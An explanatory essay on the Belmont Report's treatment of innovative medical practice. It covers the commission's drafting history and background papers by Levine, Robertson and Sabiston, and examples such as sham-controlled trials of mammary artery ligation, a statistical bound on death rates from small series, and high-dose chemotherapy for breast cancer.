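# Innovative practice and the Belmont Report's call to study radically new procedures

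## What does the Belmont Report say about untested treatment?

The Belmont Report is a short American statement of the ethics of research on human beings. The eleven-member National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research wrote it. Congress created the commission in July 1974, and it last met in September 1978. Kenneth Ryan, chief of staff at a Boston women's hospital, chaired the commission. The other members included physicians, lawyers, ethicists, behavioural scientists and Dorothy Height, president of the National Council of Negro Women. The government published the report in April 1979, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the full text online. The report is named after the conference centre where the commissioners spent four days in February 1976.

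The Belmont Report is best known for three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and the requirements the commissioners drew from them: informed consent, a weighing of risks against benefits, and fair selection of subjects. The four paragraphs of Part A, which come before the principles, cover the boundary between research and medical practice. That boundary determines which activities go before an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. An IRB considers whether a study's likely benefits justify its risks, and what the investigators will tell the people they enrol. A doctor who is only treating a patient does not need IRB approval, even if nobody has tried the treatment before.

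### Part A, sentence by sentence

The Belmont Report opens by saying that people need to tell research from accepted therapy "in order to know what activities ought to undergo review". It says the two are confused because they often happen together, as when a study evaluates a therapy, and because people call notable departures from standard care "experimental" without defining the word.

The Belmont Report defines practice, "for the most part", as interventions designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient, with a reasonable expectation of success. The purpose of practice is diagnosis, prevention or therapy. The report defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis, permit conclusions and so contribute to "generalizable knowledge", such as theories or statements of relationships. Researchers usually describe it in a formal protocol that sets out an objective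 and the procedures for reaching it.

Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, trace the hedge "for the most part" to a late draft and to awkward cases such as blood donation, where a doctor puts a needle into one person to benefit another. Donors aren't considered research subjects, so the commissioners loosened the definition of practice and left the definition of research alone. The word "usually" similarly allows for research without a protocol, though a protocol is a common sign of research. Beauchamp and Saghai read the definition as requiring only that research aim at generalizable knowledge. They note with some surprise that neither the commissioners nor anyone since had carefully analysed what "generalizable knowledge" means. The commissioners introduced the phrase to separate scientific findings from what a doctor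 learns about one patient from a blood test.

Both definitions depend on the purpose of the activity. Neither mentions how dangerous the treatment is, and the definition of practice refers to evidence only through the phrase "reasonable expectation of success".

The third paragraph concerns untested treatment. When a clinician departs in a significant way from standard or accepted practice, the commissioners write, the innovation "does not, in and of itself, constitute research". The next sentence adds that an "experimental" procedure, meaning one that is new, untested or different, does not automatically count as research. Both statements follow from the definitions. A surgeon who improvises an operation to save a patient is trying to help that patient and has no hypothesis about anyone else. A significant departure from accepted treatment, made to help a patient and outside a research protocol,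 is usually called innovative practice, or innovative therapy in older texts. The American Medical Association's *Ethically Sound Innovation in Medical Practice* (2022) instead treats innovation as a third category, which shares features with research and patient care but is distinct from both. Part A of the Belmont Report does not include this category.

Having let innovation out of the research category, the commissioners pull part of it back. Radically new procedures "should, however, be made the object of formal research at an early stage", to find out whether they are safe and effective. This does not reclassify the procedure. A radically new operation remains practice until somebody builds a study around it; the sentence says that somebody ought to. From this the commissioners conclude that "medical practice committees, for example" have the responsibility to insist that a major innovation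 go into a formal research project. A medical practice committee is a hospital or professional body that reviews clinical care, and it is a different thing from an IRB. (A footnote here leaves social experiments to some later commission.)

The last paragraph says that research and practice may occur together, and that as a general rule any element of research brings the whole activity under review. Beauchamp and Saghai explain the rule as an answer to investigators who labelled their research "practice" to keep it away from an IRB. Robert Levine, the physician who wrote background papers for the commissioners, gives examples of such elements in the National Commission's *Appendix to Belmont Report*. In one, a doctor with an unusual patient orders more tests than good care requires, hoping to publish a case report, and the extra tests are research. In another, investigators compare two drugs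 that every doctor already accepts. Giving either drug alone would be ordinary practice, but the comparison is research, and the patients should be told that they are subjects in it.

Levine's second example and the third paragraph together imply, oddly, that comparing two familiar drugs requires an IRB's approval but performing an operation for the first time in history may not.

### What the passage leaves open

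*The Belmont Report and Innovative Practice* (2020) credits the commissioners with real progress on the subject but fairly calls their discussion "brief and somewhat cryptic". Within four sentences they refer to a "significant" departure, a "radically new" procedure and a "major" innovation, and define none of these terms. The last two presumably mean the same thing. The first seems to be a lower threshold, because a significant departure takes a treatment out of standard practice, but the commissioners call for formal research only on radically new procedures. Readers confuse the two thresholds. *Oversight in Surgical Innovation*, for example, says the report calls for formal research on any care that deviates significantly from the norm, which is much broader than what the commissioners wrote.

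In *Innovative Practice, Clinical Research, and the Ethical Advancement of Medicine*, the philosopher Jake Earl points out that "standard or accepted practice" could mean the habits of one doctor, one hospital or a whole country, and could refer to what most doctors do or to what the law or their profession requires. A surgeon who operates in the afternoon when all her colleagues operate in the morning has departed from local custom, but no one would call her an innovator. Doctors also depart from standard practice for different reasons. One may prescribe a nonstandard drug only because it costs the patient less.

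The Belmont Report does not define when the "early stage" begins or ends. The commissioners might have meant the first patient, the point at which the surgeon has stopped changing the technique, or any time before other hospitals adopt it. The report gives medical practice committees only as an example of who must act, and it names no others. It also does not say what happens if a hospital has no such committee, or if the committee never hears of the operation. It assigns no other body to step in and gives an IRB no power to require that the case be sent to it for review.

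Critics object to the passage for opposite reasons. The bioethicist George Agich argues that it creates a bias toward putting innovative treatments under an IRB-approved protocol, on the assumption that formal research is usually feasible early in a treatment's development. A post from PRIM&R, an association of people who work in research ethics, criticises the report for seeming to give much of medicine a free pass by relying on practice committees. These objections are compatible because the commissioners stated a strong presumption in favour of formal research but provided almost no means of enforcing it.

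The Belmont Report says that radically new procedures "should" be formally studied, but this is not binding. Unlike most of the commission's other reports, it makes no specific recommendations for administrative action; the commissioners asked the government to adopt it whole as a statement of policy. The binding American rules are the federal regulations reproduced in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018), under which institutions give assurances about research that a federal department conducts or supports. These regulations define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge, a definition also quoted on MICA's *Institutional Review Board* page. They include the commissioners' phrase "generalizable knowledge" but not their sentence on radically new procedures, so a surgeon who ignores that sentence breaks no federal rule by doing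 so. *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation of surgical innovations* describes the result in North American surgery as self-regulation, because except for drugs and devices, no formal framework applies unless surgeons choose to present their work as research.

### New treatments and untested ones

Part A addresses new procedures, which are only some of the treatments that remain untested. A nonvalidated intervention is any treatment, new or old, that nobody has adequately tested for safety and effectiveness. Many are old. Prolotherapy, the injection of an irritant solution into painful joints and ligaments, dates from the late 19th century, and *Ethics, Evidence Based Sports Medicine, and the Use of Platelet Rich Plasma* still groups it with treatments that lack a robust base of evidence. Levine's 1975 list of things that needed to be taken off the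 "market" included routine catheterization of the bladder for diagnosis, removal of the thymus gland "for convenience", and the use of X-ray fluoroscopes to fit shoes.

Novelty and lack of testing are therefore distinct, and Mastroleo and Holzer, in *New non-validated practice*, base their definition of innovative practice on that distinction. A drug that has just passed its trials is new and validated, whereas a customary operation that no one ever tested is neither. Innovative practice in the sense that worries people is both new and nonvalidated, and Mastroleo and Holzer observe that the commissioners were much clearer about novelty than about lack of validation. The commissioners wrote that "experimental" might mean "new, untested or different", but in the next sentence they called for formal research only on what is radically new.

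The commissioners were well aware that treatments already in routine use could be untested. In Part B they say that one benefit of research is that it can show accepted routine practices to be dangerous. An early draft of the boundaries section gave practice committees a duty to appraise poorly validated techniques already in use, but the final text omits it. Under Part A as written, a doctor who gives an untested treatment that all her colleagues also give has not departed from standard practice, so the call for formal research does not apply to her.

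### One operation, three settings

Suppose a surgeon devises an operation that nobody has performed or tested, and that everyone would agree is radically new.

**(a) She performs it once, on a patient for whom everything else has failed.** Her aim is to help him, so this is not research. Read strictly, the report might not count it as practice either, because practice requires a reasonable expectation of success and a last resort may not offer much of one. Mastroleo and Holzer avoid this problem by arguing that what counts as reasonable for a patient with no alternatives differs from what counts as reasonable in regular care. That seems right, although the commissioners did not write it. Either way, no IRB reviews the operation.

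The patient's consent is then ordinary clinical consent. The usual medical standard of disclosure is what practitioners in the field commonly tell people. In Part C of the report, the commissioners reject this standard as inadequate for research, because research takes place where no common understanding exists yet. Their reasoning is awkward here, because no common understanding exists of an operation performed for the first time either.

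**(b) She performs it on twenty patients, without a protocol.** Neither definition depends on the number of patients. If she meant each operation to help that patient, these are twenty instances of innovative practice, and an IRB still reviews none of them. However, the sentence on radically new procedures was written for just this situation. By the twentieth patient, it is hard to argue that the early stage for formal research has yet to arrive, and a practice committee that knew of the series ought to have insisted on a study. Earl reports that some hospitals have since set caps of between three and ten patients, after which the surgeon needs an IRB-approved protocol unless the hospital adopts the procedure as its standard of care.

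If she is also trying to find out whether the operation works in general, say by scheduling extra scans to complete her data, there is an element of research and the whole activity should go to the IRB. The lack of a protocol does not exempt her. Levine wrote that work of this kind should count as research even without a plan, and that those doing it should ordinarily plan it and send it for review. But the classification depends on her intention, which she herself reports. According to PRIM&R's post, some people who want to avoid the IRB cite the "generalizable knowledge" test to show that they don't need review. Bioethics Today's *"Innovative Treatment" vs Research* sensibly advises clinicians in doubt to ask the board.

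In January 2016 the physician Paul Marik gave intravenous vitamin C, with two other drugs, to a woman dying of sepsis, and she recovered. After two more successes, Earl recounts, he persuaded his hospital to make the mixture its standard of care. He and his colleagues published a retrospective study of the results only afterwards. Three patients were enough to make an innovation accepted practice at his hospital, so using it there no longer departed from the standard.

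Surgeons do the same on a larger scale. *Navigating uncharted territory in surgical innovation* reviewed 57 studies of nonstandard weight-loss operations, covering 10,825 patients, and found that the first publication on a procedure reported a median of 39 patients. Ethics committees had approved 47 of the studies, but the reviewers could confirm for only six that the investigators had registered the study by the time they enrolled patients. An approval in a published paper may cover only a review of past charts, so we can't tell how many committees considered the operation before the patients had it.

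**(c) She writes a protocol first and operates on the twenty under it.** This is research, and the IRB reviews it before she operates. She may still hope to cure every patient, since the commissioners say that research and practice can go on together. She should tell her patients that they are taking part in a study, what its purpose and risks are, what the alternatives are, and that they may withdraw. Part A does not require a control group or random assignment. A written objective and procedures for reaching it make a protocol, so a series of twenty operations, planned in advance and reviewed, would count as formal research in the commissioners' sense, even if twenty patients were too few to show that the operation is safe and effective.

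## How did the National Commission arrive at its rule on new procedures?

U.S. Congress' *Quality of health care* (1973) records the hearings on medical experiments with human beings that Senator Edward Kennedy's subcommittee on health held from February to July 1973. Witnesses discussed alleged research scandals and the weaknesses of the federal guidelines. In his opening statement on 21 February, Kennedy also criticized ordinary medicine. He wanted doctors to adopt an innovation only after research had validated it. He said they had almost unlimited freedom in treating patients and little quality control, so a technique could become established before anyone understood it. Without accusing anyone of malice, he asked whether the country could tolerate a system in which "the individual physician is the sole determinant of the safety of an experimental procedure".

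Jay Katz, a founder of bioethics, testified twice. When Kennedy asked him to name the hardest problems a future commission would face, Katz raised the boundary between research and therapy. Doctors had wide latitude in treating patients, and he saw an "increasing trend to label certain studies not as experiments but as therapy", because the guidelines did not cover therapy. Beauchamp and Saghai, who reconstructed this history from transcripts and archived drafts, found no other witness who spoke of "boundaries". They think Congress probably took the word from Katz when it told the National Commission to consider the boundaries between research and "the accepted and routine practice of medicine". The subcommittee held hearings between 30 April and 10 July on bills including H.R. 7724, which created the commission (Senate Labor and Public Welfare Committee, *Quality of health care human experimentation,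 1973, pt. 4*, 1973).

Katz was worried about investigators who passed off research as treatment, whereas Kennedy was worried about doctors who used untested treatments and sincerely meant to treat their patients. A good definition of research would help to catch the investigators, but no definition based on the doctor's purpose can cover the doctors Kennedy described, because their purpose is treatment. The commissioners faced both problems, but their mandate covered only research.

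### Should a board review innovation as research?

Robert Levine wrote the first paper on the subject in July 1975 and an addendum that September. Both are in the National Commission's appendix. He began by telling the commissioners it was fortunate that they did not need sharp definitions, since nobody could sort everything health professionals do into research and practice without overlap. Some activities are purely research and some are purely practice, but Levine was interested in the rest.

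He observed that people distinguish practice from research in two ways. A doctor usually goes by intent, and considers herself to be practising medicine if she is using what she believes is the best available treatment for the patient. A group, such as a panel of colleagues or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), asks whether the treatment has been accepted or approved. The two methods conflict when a doctor is convinced that a technique is the best available but her peers would disagree. The FDA settled the matter for drugs by treating any use of an unapproved drug as research, whatever the doctor intended, but surgery had no such agency.

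In the July paper, Levine defined innovative therapy as treatment that doctors had not tested enough to meet the standards of their peers or of a regulator. In the September addendum, he defined it by newness, and he counted an old treatment as new if a doctor used it for a new purpose or at a new dose. Aspirin was an old painkiller, but giving it to prevent blood clots was an innovation, as was removing the thyroid gland to relieve chest pain from heart disease. An old operation that nobody had ever tested might fall under the July definition but clearly falls outside the September one. The commissioners' final text follows the addendum in referring to "radically new" procedures, although Levine later came to prefer the word "nonvalidated".

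Levine used the FDA's rules for drugs as a model for how to test innovations. Investigators first study a drug in animals. In phase I they give it to a few people, usually healthy, to learn how toxic it is. In phase II they give it under tight control to a small number of patients who have the disease. In phase III they give it to many more patients, in conditions closer to ordinary practice. Levine placed innovative therapy in phases II and III, because nobody expects phase I to benefit its participants. He wrote that doctors can predict very little about harms or benefits at the start of phase II. Their predictions improve with each use, and do so faster if they set up those uses as research.

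Levine knew that surgery fits the phased model of drug testing badly. The surgeon Francis Moore, whose 1969 essay on therapeutic innovation Levine drew on, had pointed out that surgeons cannot start with a small dose of surgery and work up to a toxic one. Levine replied that some drug trials skip phase I too. Investigators take highly toxic cancer drugs straight from animals to patients for whom other treatment has failed, because it would be wrong to expose healthy people to them. Levine thought a surgeon could likewise go from animals to patients. If no suitable animal existed, she should at least have a theoretical reason to expect a benefit.

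Levine had no comparable answer to the problem that an operation's results depend on the surgeon's skill. He warned that when an experienced heart team reports good results with an operation, nobody can assume that less practised surgeons will match them. (He thought this was partly true of drugs as well. Methotrexate could do great good with little risk when an experienced cancer specialist used it, but could be deadly when used by many other doctors.) A trial of an operation therefore tests the surgeons along with the procedure, and a single approval modelled on the FDA's would be of little use in predicting the results at other hospitals.

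Levine nevertheless recommended that doctors conduct innovative therapy, and IRBs review it, as if it were research. The doctor should tell the patient that the treatment had at least partly a research purpose. Where necessary, expert groups could judge safety and effectiveness as the FDA did for drugs, though he did not think this required new federal agencies. He limited the proposal to "substantive" innovations, because doctors routinely adjust doses and surgeons routinely depart from standard technique to suit individual patients. He made an exception for emergencies. If a patient's life was in danger, no alternative existed and the hospital was not equipped to collect data, the doctor should go ahead without asking an IRB and expect to answer for it afterwards, probably to the hospital's board.

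He argued mainly that it was better to run controlled experiments while doctors were still developing a treatment than after it had become customary. As evidence he cited the government's attempt to evaluate drugs already on the market. In 1966 the National Academy of Sciences, under contract to the FDA, began reviewing whether drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962 worked. It reported in 1969. Six years later the FDA was still acting on the recommendations, and many drugs with doubtful evidence were still on sale.

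### Robertson's test of primary intent

The lawyer John Robertson replied in a paper dated 31 December 1975. He accepted that innovative therapy was dangerous, and described the dangers more fully than Levine had. The side effects of a new procedure are unknown, and doctors are not yet good at it. The doctor may want to build a career or help future patients, and this may affect what she recommends and what she tells the patient. Doctors who see themselves as giving therapy also tend not to record results reliably, so a useless treatment may look successful and become standard.

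Robertson did not think existing safeguards dealt with these dangers. A patient could sue for malpractice only after an injury, and had to show that he was worse off than he would have been without the treatment. Hospital committees might never hear of an innovation, and when they did, they might give too much weight to scientific progress. A new federal programme had panels of doctors review care, but it covered only patients on Medicare and Medicaid. Calling the treatment "research" made little difference in court either. Judges asked whether the doctor had acted reasonably given the patient's condition and prospects, and an IRB's approval did not give the doctor immunity.

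Even so, Robertson opposed sending all innovative therapy to IRBs. He proposed to classify an activity by its primary intent. A doctor who departs from standard treatment is doing research if she does so mainly to learn something beyond what this patient needs, and giving therapy if she does so mainly to help him. The test is whether she would have done the same thing if she had not wanted to gather data. Robertson reasoned that research subjects get special protection because investigators have interests that compete with theirs, so he saw no need for that protection when no such interest influences the doctor.

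He had three objections to Levine's position. He thought the definition of research was too broad because it included treatment given primarily for the patient's benefit. He thought Levine cared too much about systematic study, which could put future patients ahead of the current one and might delay or deny the current patient's treatment. He also thought Levine had overlooked the legal and administrative difficulties.

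The first two are weaker than they look. In the first, Robertson says Levine covers all "nonsubstantive" departures from custom, but those are the ones Levine had left out. Robertson probably meant "substantive". On the second, Levine had written that the research should not obstruct the doctor's effort to benefit the patient, and he had already exempted emergencies. But a delay could still hurt a patient when there was no emergency, and Levine did not discuss this.

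The third objection is much stronger. Research takes place in a limited number of institutions, but doctors innovate wherever they practise. Hospitals without an IRB would have to create one, and it was unclear how any board could oversee a private office. Existing boards would need permanent staff, and patients would probably pay for them. Robertson also expected doctors to challenge the requirement in court. The Supreme Court had protected the doctor-patient relationship in *Doe v. Bolton*, a 1973 abortion case, so the government would have to show a compelling reason to intrude on it. Nobody had data showing that IRBs reduced risks, and the available studies suggested they did little to improve consent. Robertson, who had served on an IRB, doubted that boards could turn isolated uses of a treatment into controlled trials.

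Levine's proposal resembled the existing rules. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), as HHS was then called, already treated a person as a "subject at risk" if someone departed from the established and accepted methods of meeting that person's needs. On Robertson's reading, this brought innovative therapy under IRB review in institutions that had given HEW the usual assurances, though he thought the wording left room for argument. Few doctors submitted their innovations for review, before or after using them. The commissioners moved away from a requirement that HEW had not enforced when they later wrote that an innovation is not in itself research.

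Robertson admitted that his test depended on the honesty of the people it was meant to control. A doctor judging her own motives has every incentive to find therapeutic ones, and nobody can penalise her for getting it wrong. He replied that Levine's rule had the same defect, because an observer usually couldn't tell that a doctor was departing from standard practice unless she admitted it. In a footnote he allowed for exceptions, such as a doctor who covers a patient with newspapers to treat cancer. But an operation never performed before is surely more like the newspapers than like a slightly unusual prescription. Colleagues in the operating room can see that it is new, but not why the surgeon is doing it. Levine's criterion is therefore easier to enforce for major surgical innovations, and Robertson's leaves more room for the relabelling that Katz had warned about.

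Robertson came close to conceding the point for first uses. When a surgeon performs an operation for the first time, knowledge is bound to result, and Robertson thought the wish to gain it was likely to be at least as strong as the wish to treat. He gave the first heart transplant and the first mechanical heart as examples. The surgeons undeniably meant to help their patients, but they could hardly have claimed to have no interest in learning whether the procedure worked. He allowed that a special rule for first uses might be justified, though later uses could still be purely therapeutic.

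Robertson wanted other protections for patients when an innovation remained therapy. He thought the law everywhere should go beyond customary disclosure and require doctors to tell patients about risks, benefits and alternatives, and that the treatment is new or experimental. In lawsuits over deliberate departures from standard therapy, he would have shifted the burden of proof to the doctor, who would have to show that the likely benefits to the patient outweighed the risks. He thought making doctors pay for every injury regardless of fault needed more study, since it might deter them from innovations worth trying. He also asked the profession to set clearer standards, and to consider having doctors consult colleagues before using an innovation and submit to a review afterwards.

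Perry London and Gerald Klerman, in a paper on mental health for the commission, argued that the boundary between practice and research should depend on how much is known about whether a treatment works, rather than on the practitioner's intent. The less scientists had established about a treatment, the more its use became research. This test would have covered untested treatments old and new, which is roughly what Kennedy had asked for, but it would also have reclassified a great deal of everyday medicine as research.

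### A surgeon's evidence

The commission asked David Sabiston to write about surgery. Like Levine, he thought no group of experts would consistently agree on a line between established practice and experiment. Removing an inflamed appendix was established practice, and a study with no prospect of helping the patient was plainly an experiment. He put intestinal bypass operations for obesity in a "gray zone" between the two.

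Sabiston, a surgeon, advised the commissioners to play down intent because it is almost impossible to prove. He looked instead at what the surgeon was doing. Surgeons generally insist on trying a new operation in animals, he wrote, but when one of them first performs it on a human being, "by definition it must be termed an experiment". The patient must then hear everything known about it, including the risks. This goes further than Robertson's concession, even though surgeons had the most to lose from such a rule.

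He also explained why no rule could require advance approval for everything. In 1915 Bertram Bernheim operated on a man with a bulging artery behind the knee, expecting to use part of the artery's own wall to keep blood flowing to the lower leg. Once he had opened the leg, he found the wall too thin and weak, so he bridged the gap with a length of the patient's vein and avoided an amputation. Bernheim could not have consulted a committee or the patient, who was under anaesthetic, before changing the plan, and Sabiston thought he had acted well.

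By contrast, Sabiston's other main example, coronary bypass surgery, had spread within about a decade to an estimated 50,000 or more operations a year in the United States. About two-thirds of patients got relief from chest pain, and another 15 to 20 percent got partial relief. Veterans Administration hospitals had just finished a five-year study that randomly assigned patients to surgery or medicine. It found no difference in survival except among patients with a severe narrowing of the left main coronary artery, who lived longer with surgery. Sabiston asked surgeons to attend to what was known about the benefits. He did not conclude that they should have run the trial sooner, but his figures show that an operation can become widespread before anyone knows which patients it helps to live longer.

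He made the conventional recommendation that doctors should monitor the quality of medical care through peer review, and that broadly composed panels that included lay people should decide on each research protocol. He did not say which body should review cases in the gray zone, though the first human use of an operation should presumably go to a research panel if it is an experiment.

### From four pages to four paragraphs

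When the commissioners met at the Belmont conference centre in February 1976, they gave up the premise that Levine and Sabiston shared. A subcommittee led by Commissioner Donald Seldin wrote three versions of a statement on boundaries, dated 14, 15 and 24 February. In the earliest, the members described research and accepted practice as independent classes of activity that may coexist but "do not reside along a continuum". Beauchamp and Saghai call this the segregation model and report that Levine came to accept it. They regard it as a compromise, chosen because it was practical and politically astute. An IRB has to know whether a proposal falls within its remit, and knowing that the proposal is in a gray zone is little help.

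The model had no third class for innovative therapy, so an innovation meant only to help a patient counted as practice. This was Robertson's result, although the commissioners changed his test of primary intent. He would have let a doctor with a secondary interest in research avoid review, whereas the final text requires IRB review if an activity has any element of research. On this point the commissioners were stricter than Robertson and closer to Katz.

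They then set the statement aside for a year. In February 1977 the chairman, Kenneth Ryan, said that future drafts of the Belmont Report should contain a section on boundaries. The draft of 1 April 1977 had a place for this section at the end. In December the staff put the text of 24 February 1976 at the beginning, word for word. In later drafts they cut its four pages to four short paragraphs.

The hedge "for the most part" came last, in the draft of 6 April 1978. At their fortieth meeting, that March, the commissioners were still troubled by what Levine called "practice for the benefit of others", which included blood donation, vaccination, organ transplants and the use of tranquilizers on patients in mental institutions. They did not want to reopen what they called the "philosophy of practice", and the hedge let them avoid doing so. None of these cases involved an untested operation, so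 the change did not settle how to classify innovation.

The cuts also removed the duty to evaluate techniques already in use that had not been adequately validated. The version of 24 February 1976 had assigned that duty to the bodies that review practice, such as hospital boards, tissue committees (which check the work of a hospital's surgeons), professional societies and the new federal review panels. The commissioners repeated the idea in a limited form in a separate report on health services that HEW ran or supported, the only area of medical practice their mandate covered.

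### Politics, and what survived

Commissioner Robert Cooke repeatedly reminded his colleagues that Congress had raised the question of boundaries because of unsupervised innovative therapy. He said in September 1975 that Congress had let them do little about it because giving the commission authority over medical practice would have caused such a fuss in Congress and among organised doctors that "this Commission never would have been born". He repeated the point at the Belmont meeting, saying that a bill that mentioned investigating practice would never have got out of committee.

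Beauchamp and Saghai accept this explanation. They argue that the commissioners never concluded that practice was safe enough to leave alone. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the staff, suspected that Congress was wrong to assume that research was inherently riskier than ordinary care, and he and others thought some innovative therapy might be riskier than well-designed research. According to Beauchamp and Saghai, the commissioners kept quiet about regulating practice because they lacked the authority and expected organised medicine to defeat any attempt.

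Beauchamp knew the commission at first hand, having written one of its background papers, and the transcripts support his general point. But politics doesn't explain everything. Both the deleted passage and the surviving sentence on major innovations assign their duties to the profession's own committees, so fear of federal control can't by itself explain why the commission dropped one and kept the other. The commission may have cut the passage partly to shorten the text. Doctors might also have found a review of their everyday treatments more threatening than a rule about rare new operations. Robertson's practical case against universal IRB review would have been a good reason for restraint even if Congress had been friendlier.

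Beauchamp and Saghai do not identify who wrote the sentence on radically new procedures, and its resemblance to the background papers doesn't prove that the drafters borrowed from them. Levine's influence is still the easiest to recognise. Like the sentence, he had urged doctors to study an innovation formally while they were still developing it, to learn whether it was safe and effective. But the sentence sets a higher threshold, "radically new" instead of "substantive", and leaves out his requirement of IRB review. The principle that innovation is not research merely because it is new came from Robertson's side. The Commission also kept Sabiston's division between peers, who oversee care, and IRBs, which oversee research, but it did not adopt his view that the first human use of an operation is an experiment.

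The reliance on practice committees is the weakest part of the compromise. Robertson had warned that review by colleagues did not always carry sanctions, and the final text does not address this problem. The commissioners also left out his proposal to require doctors to tell every patient when a treatment is new or experimental. He had thought this the easiest of the legal changes to make, and it did not require a committee.

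## Why study a radically new procedure early?

The commissioners did not explain why formal research on a radically new procedure has to come early. Levine had urged them to have treatments tested before they became customary, and the full argument for doing so goes roughly like this:

1. Doctors who use a new procedure informally choose their own patients, lose track of failures and have no comparison group, so their results can't show whether it works.
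2. A procedure can spread on the strength of such results before anyone tests it.
3. Once it has spread, a trial is hard to run.
4. Formal study should therefore begin before the procedure spreads.

The conclusion also depends on the judgment that sparing later patients a useless or harmful treatment justifies the burdens the study places on the first ones. It sets only a deadline for starting a study, so it does not by itself require that the first patient be in one.

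### What informal results leave out

The philosopher Alex London (2006), in *Cutting Surgical Practices at the Joints*, lists the weaknesses of the retrospective case series, in which surgeons look back over patients they have already treated. Surgeons may pick the patients most likely to do well and then report the cases that went well, and journals prefer positive results. A series also often can't separate the effect of the operation from fluctuations in the disease. Thomas (1969), in *Experiment versus Authority*, thought that for most treatments only random assignment could separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of selecting patients.

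The physician Thomas Chalmers, who campaigned for randomized trials for three decades, conceded that a few patients were enough to show that penicillin works in pneumonia and insulin in diabetic coma. But he pointed out in *The Clinical Trial* (1981) that most new therapies have at best a small advantage over the old ones. The claim that informal results can't show whether a procedure works is therefore true of most procedures, but not all.

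Surgery for angina, the chest pain that comes from poor blood supply to the heart, is the standard example. The two internal mammary arteries run down the inside of the chest wall and connect through small vessels with the arteries of the heart. Surgeons reasoned that tying off the mammary arteries would send more blood to the heart. According to *The Human Coronary Collateral Circulation, Its Extracardiac Anastomoses and Their Therapeutic Promotion*, the Italian surgeon Fieschi first did this in 1939, through a small incision under local anaesthetic. In the 1950s another Italian team, led by Battezzati, reported that patients' symptoms consistently improved, but had no control group. Hostiuc, Rentea and colleagues (2016), in *Placebo in Surgical Research*, call the operation the most popular treatment for angina at the end of that decade. They presumably mean the most popular operation,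 since patients were also taking nitroglycerin.

Leonard Cobb and his colleagues doubted the results and published a trial of 17 patients in 1959. They tied the arteries of eight patients and gave the other nine a sham operation, with the same local anaesthetic and a skin incision but no tying. Five of the eight and five of the nine reported significant improvement. Only two patients did better on exercise tests afterwards, both from the sham group. One of them went from four minutes of exercise to ten, according to *Strengthening the ethical assessment of placebo-controlled surgical trials*.

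A Kansas team, Dimond, Kittle and Crockett, published a similar trial in 1960, *Comparison of Internal Mammary Artery Ligation and Sham Operation for Angina Pectoris*. They chose 18 patients with typical angina and an abnormal electrocardiogram. The surgeon exposed the arteries in all of them, then tied them in 13 patients chosen at random and left them untied in the other five. Neither the patients nor the cardiologists who followed them knew whose arteries had been tied. Ten of the 13 had lasting relief, and so did all five sham patients. One sham patient told his doctor that he "could feel the difference the moment the arteries were tied off". Another said he felt much better and died suddenly the next day. Of the 15 patients with lasting relief, 13 still had abnormal electrocardiograms when they exercised.

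Across the two trials, 15 of 21 patients (71 percent) improved after the real operation, and 10 of 14 (also 71 percent) improved after the sham. Combining the results this way is crude because the trials defined improvement differently. A surgeon who had performed only the real operation would have seen 71 percent of patients improve and would have had no reason to doubt the operation.

Cobb's team told patients that nobody had proved the operation effective, but not that they were in a controlled trial or that some would have a sham operation. This disclosure would not meet the Belmont Report's standard of consent.

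The trials discredited the operation, but with so few patients they could not rule out a modest benefit. Bigler, Kieninger-Gräfitsch and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Efficacy of Permanent Internal Mammary Artery Occlusion in Chronic Coronary Syndrome*, revived the idea by blocking one mammary artery with a small plug. They planned for 246 patients but recruited only 101 in three years. After six weeks, patients with the plug could exercise 23 seconds longer than before and those given a sham procedure 4 seconds longer, a difference that could easily be chance. Some secondary measures favoured the plug. When the researchers briefly blocked a heart artery with a balloon, 20 of 48 patients with the plug no longer felt angina, compared with 9 of 47 in the sham group. The physiological idea may have been partly right, even though the surgeons of the 1950s had no good evidence for their operation.

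### What a run of survivors proves

Early reports of a new operation often describe a few patients who all survived. If every patient has the same chance p of dying from the operation, the chance that n patients in a row survive is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest death rate still reasonably compatible with such a run, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Patients, all of whom survived | 95% upper bound on the death rate |
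|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A surgeon who has lost none of her first ten patients can't rule out that the operation kills one in four. If the true death rate were above 26 percent, ten survivals in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. The operation may still be safe, since a perfectly safe one would give the same result. The probability that the rate is below 26 percent is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on what else she knows, for example from animals or similar operations.

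The calculation is valid only if she has counted every patient. If one of the ten had died, the bound would be 39 percent, so leaving out a single patient can change the result substantially. Selective publication can also make the bound too low. If ten surgeons each perform an operation with a true death rate of 10 percent on ten patients, three or four of them will probably have no deaths. If only those surgeons publish, a reader will find 30 or 40 patients without a death and calculate an upper bound below the true rate.

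A protocol can make sure that somebody records all ten patients and that other hospitals record theirs in the same way, but it doesn't make ten patients any more informative about the death rate. Bringing the upper bound on that rate down to 1 percent takes 300 patients without a death, which is more than one surgeon is likely to treat while a procedure is new. If nobody collects the early cases, the procedure will probably have spread before anyone can estimate a risk that small. Even then, a low death rate would not show that the operation helps.

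### A treatment that spread too soon

High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer shows how a treatment can come into use before there is enough evidence for it. Chemotherapy destroys bone marrow, which limits the dose a patient can survive. In the 1980s oncologists began removing some of a woman's marrow, giving her several times the usual dose and then putting the marrow back. In 1993 William Peters and colleagues at Duke University reported on 85 women whose cancer had reached ten or more lymph nodes. They estimated that 72 percent were free of relapse after two and a half years, compared with 38 to 52 percent of similar women in earlier trials of ordinary chemotherapy.

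However, the women who got transplants differed from the others because they had to be fit enough for the treatment and had more scans beforehand, which excluded some whose cancer had already spread. In 1997 Rahman and colleagues at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston looked back at 1,581 women with metastatic breast cancer who had received only standard doses. The women who would have qualified for a transplant lived for a median of 30 months and the rest for 17, so selection alone could make a transplant programme look very successful.

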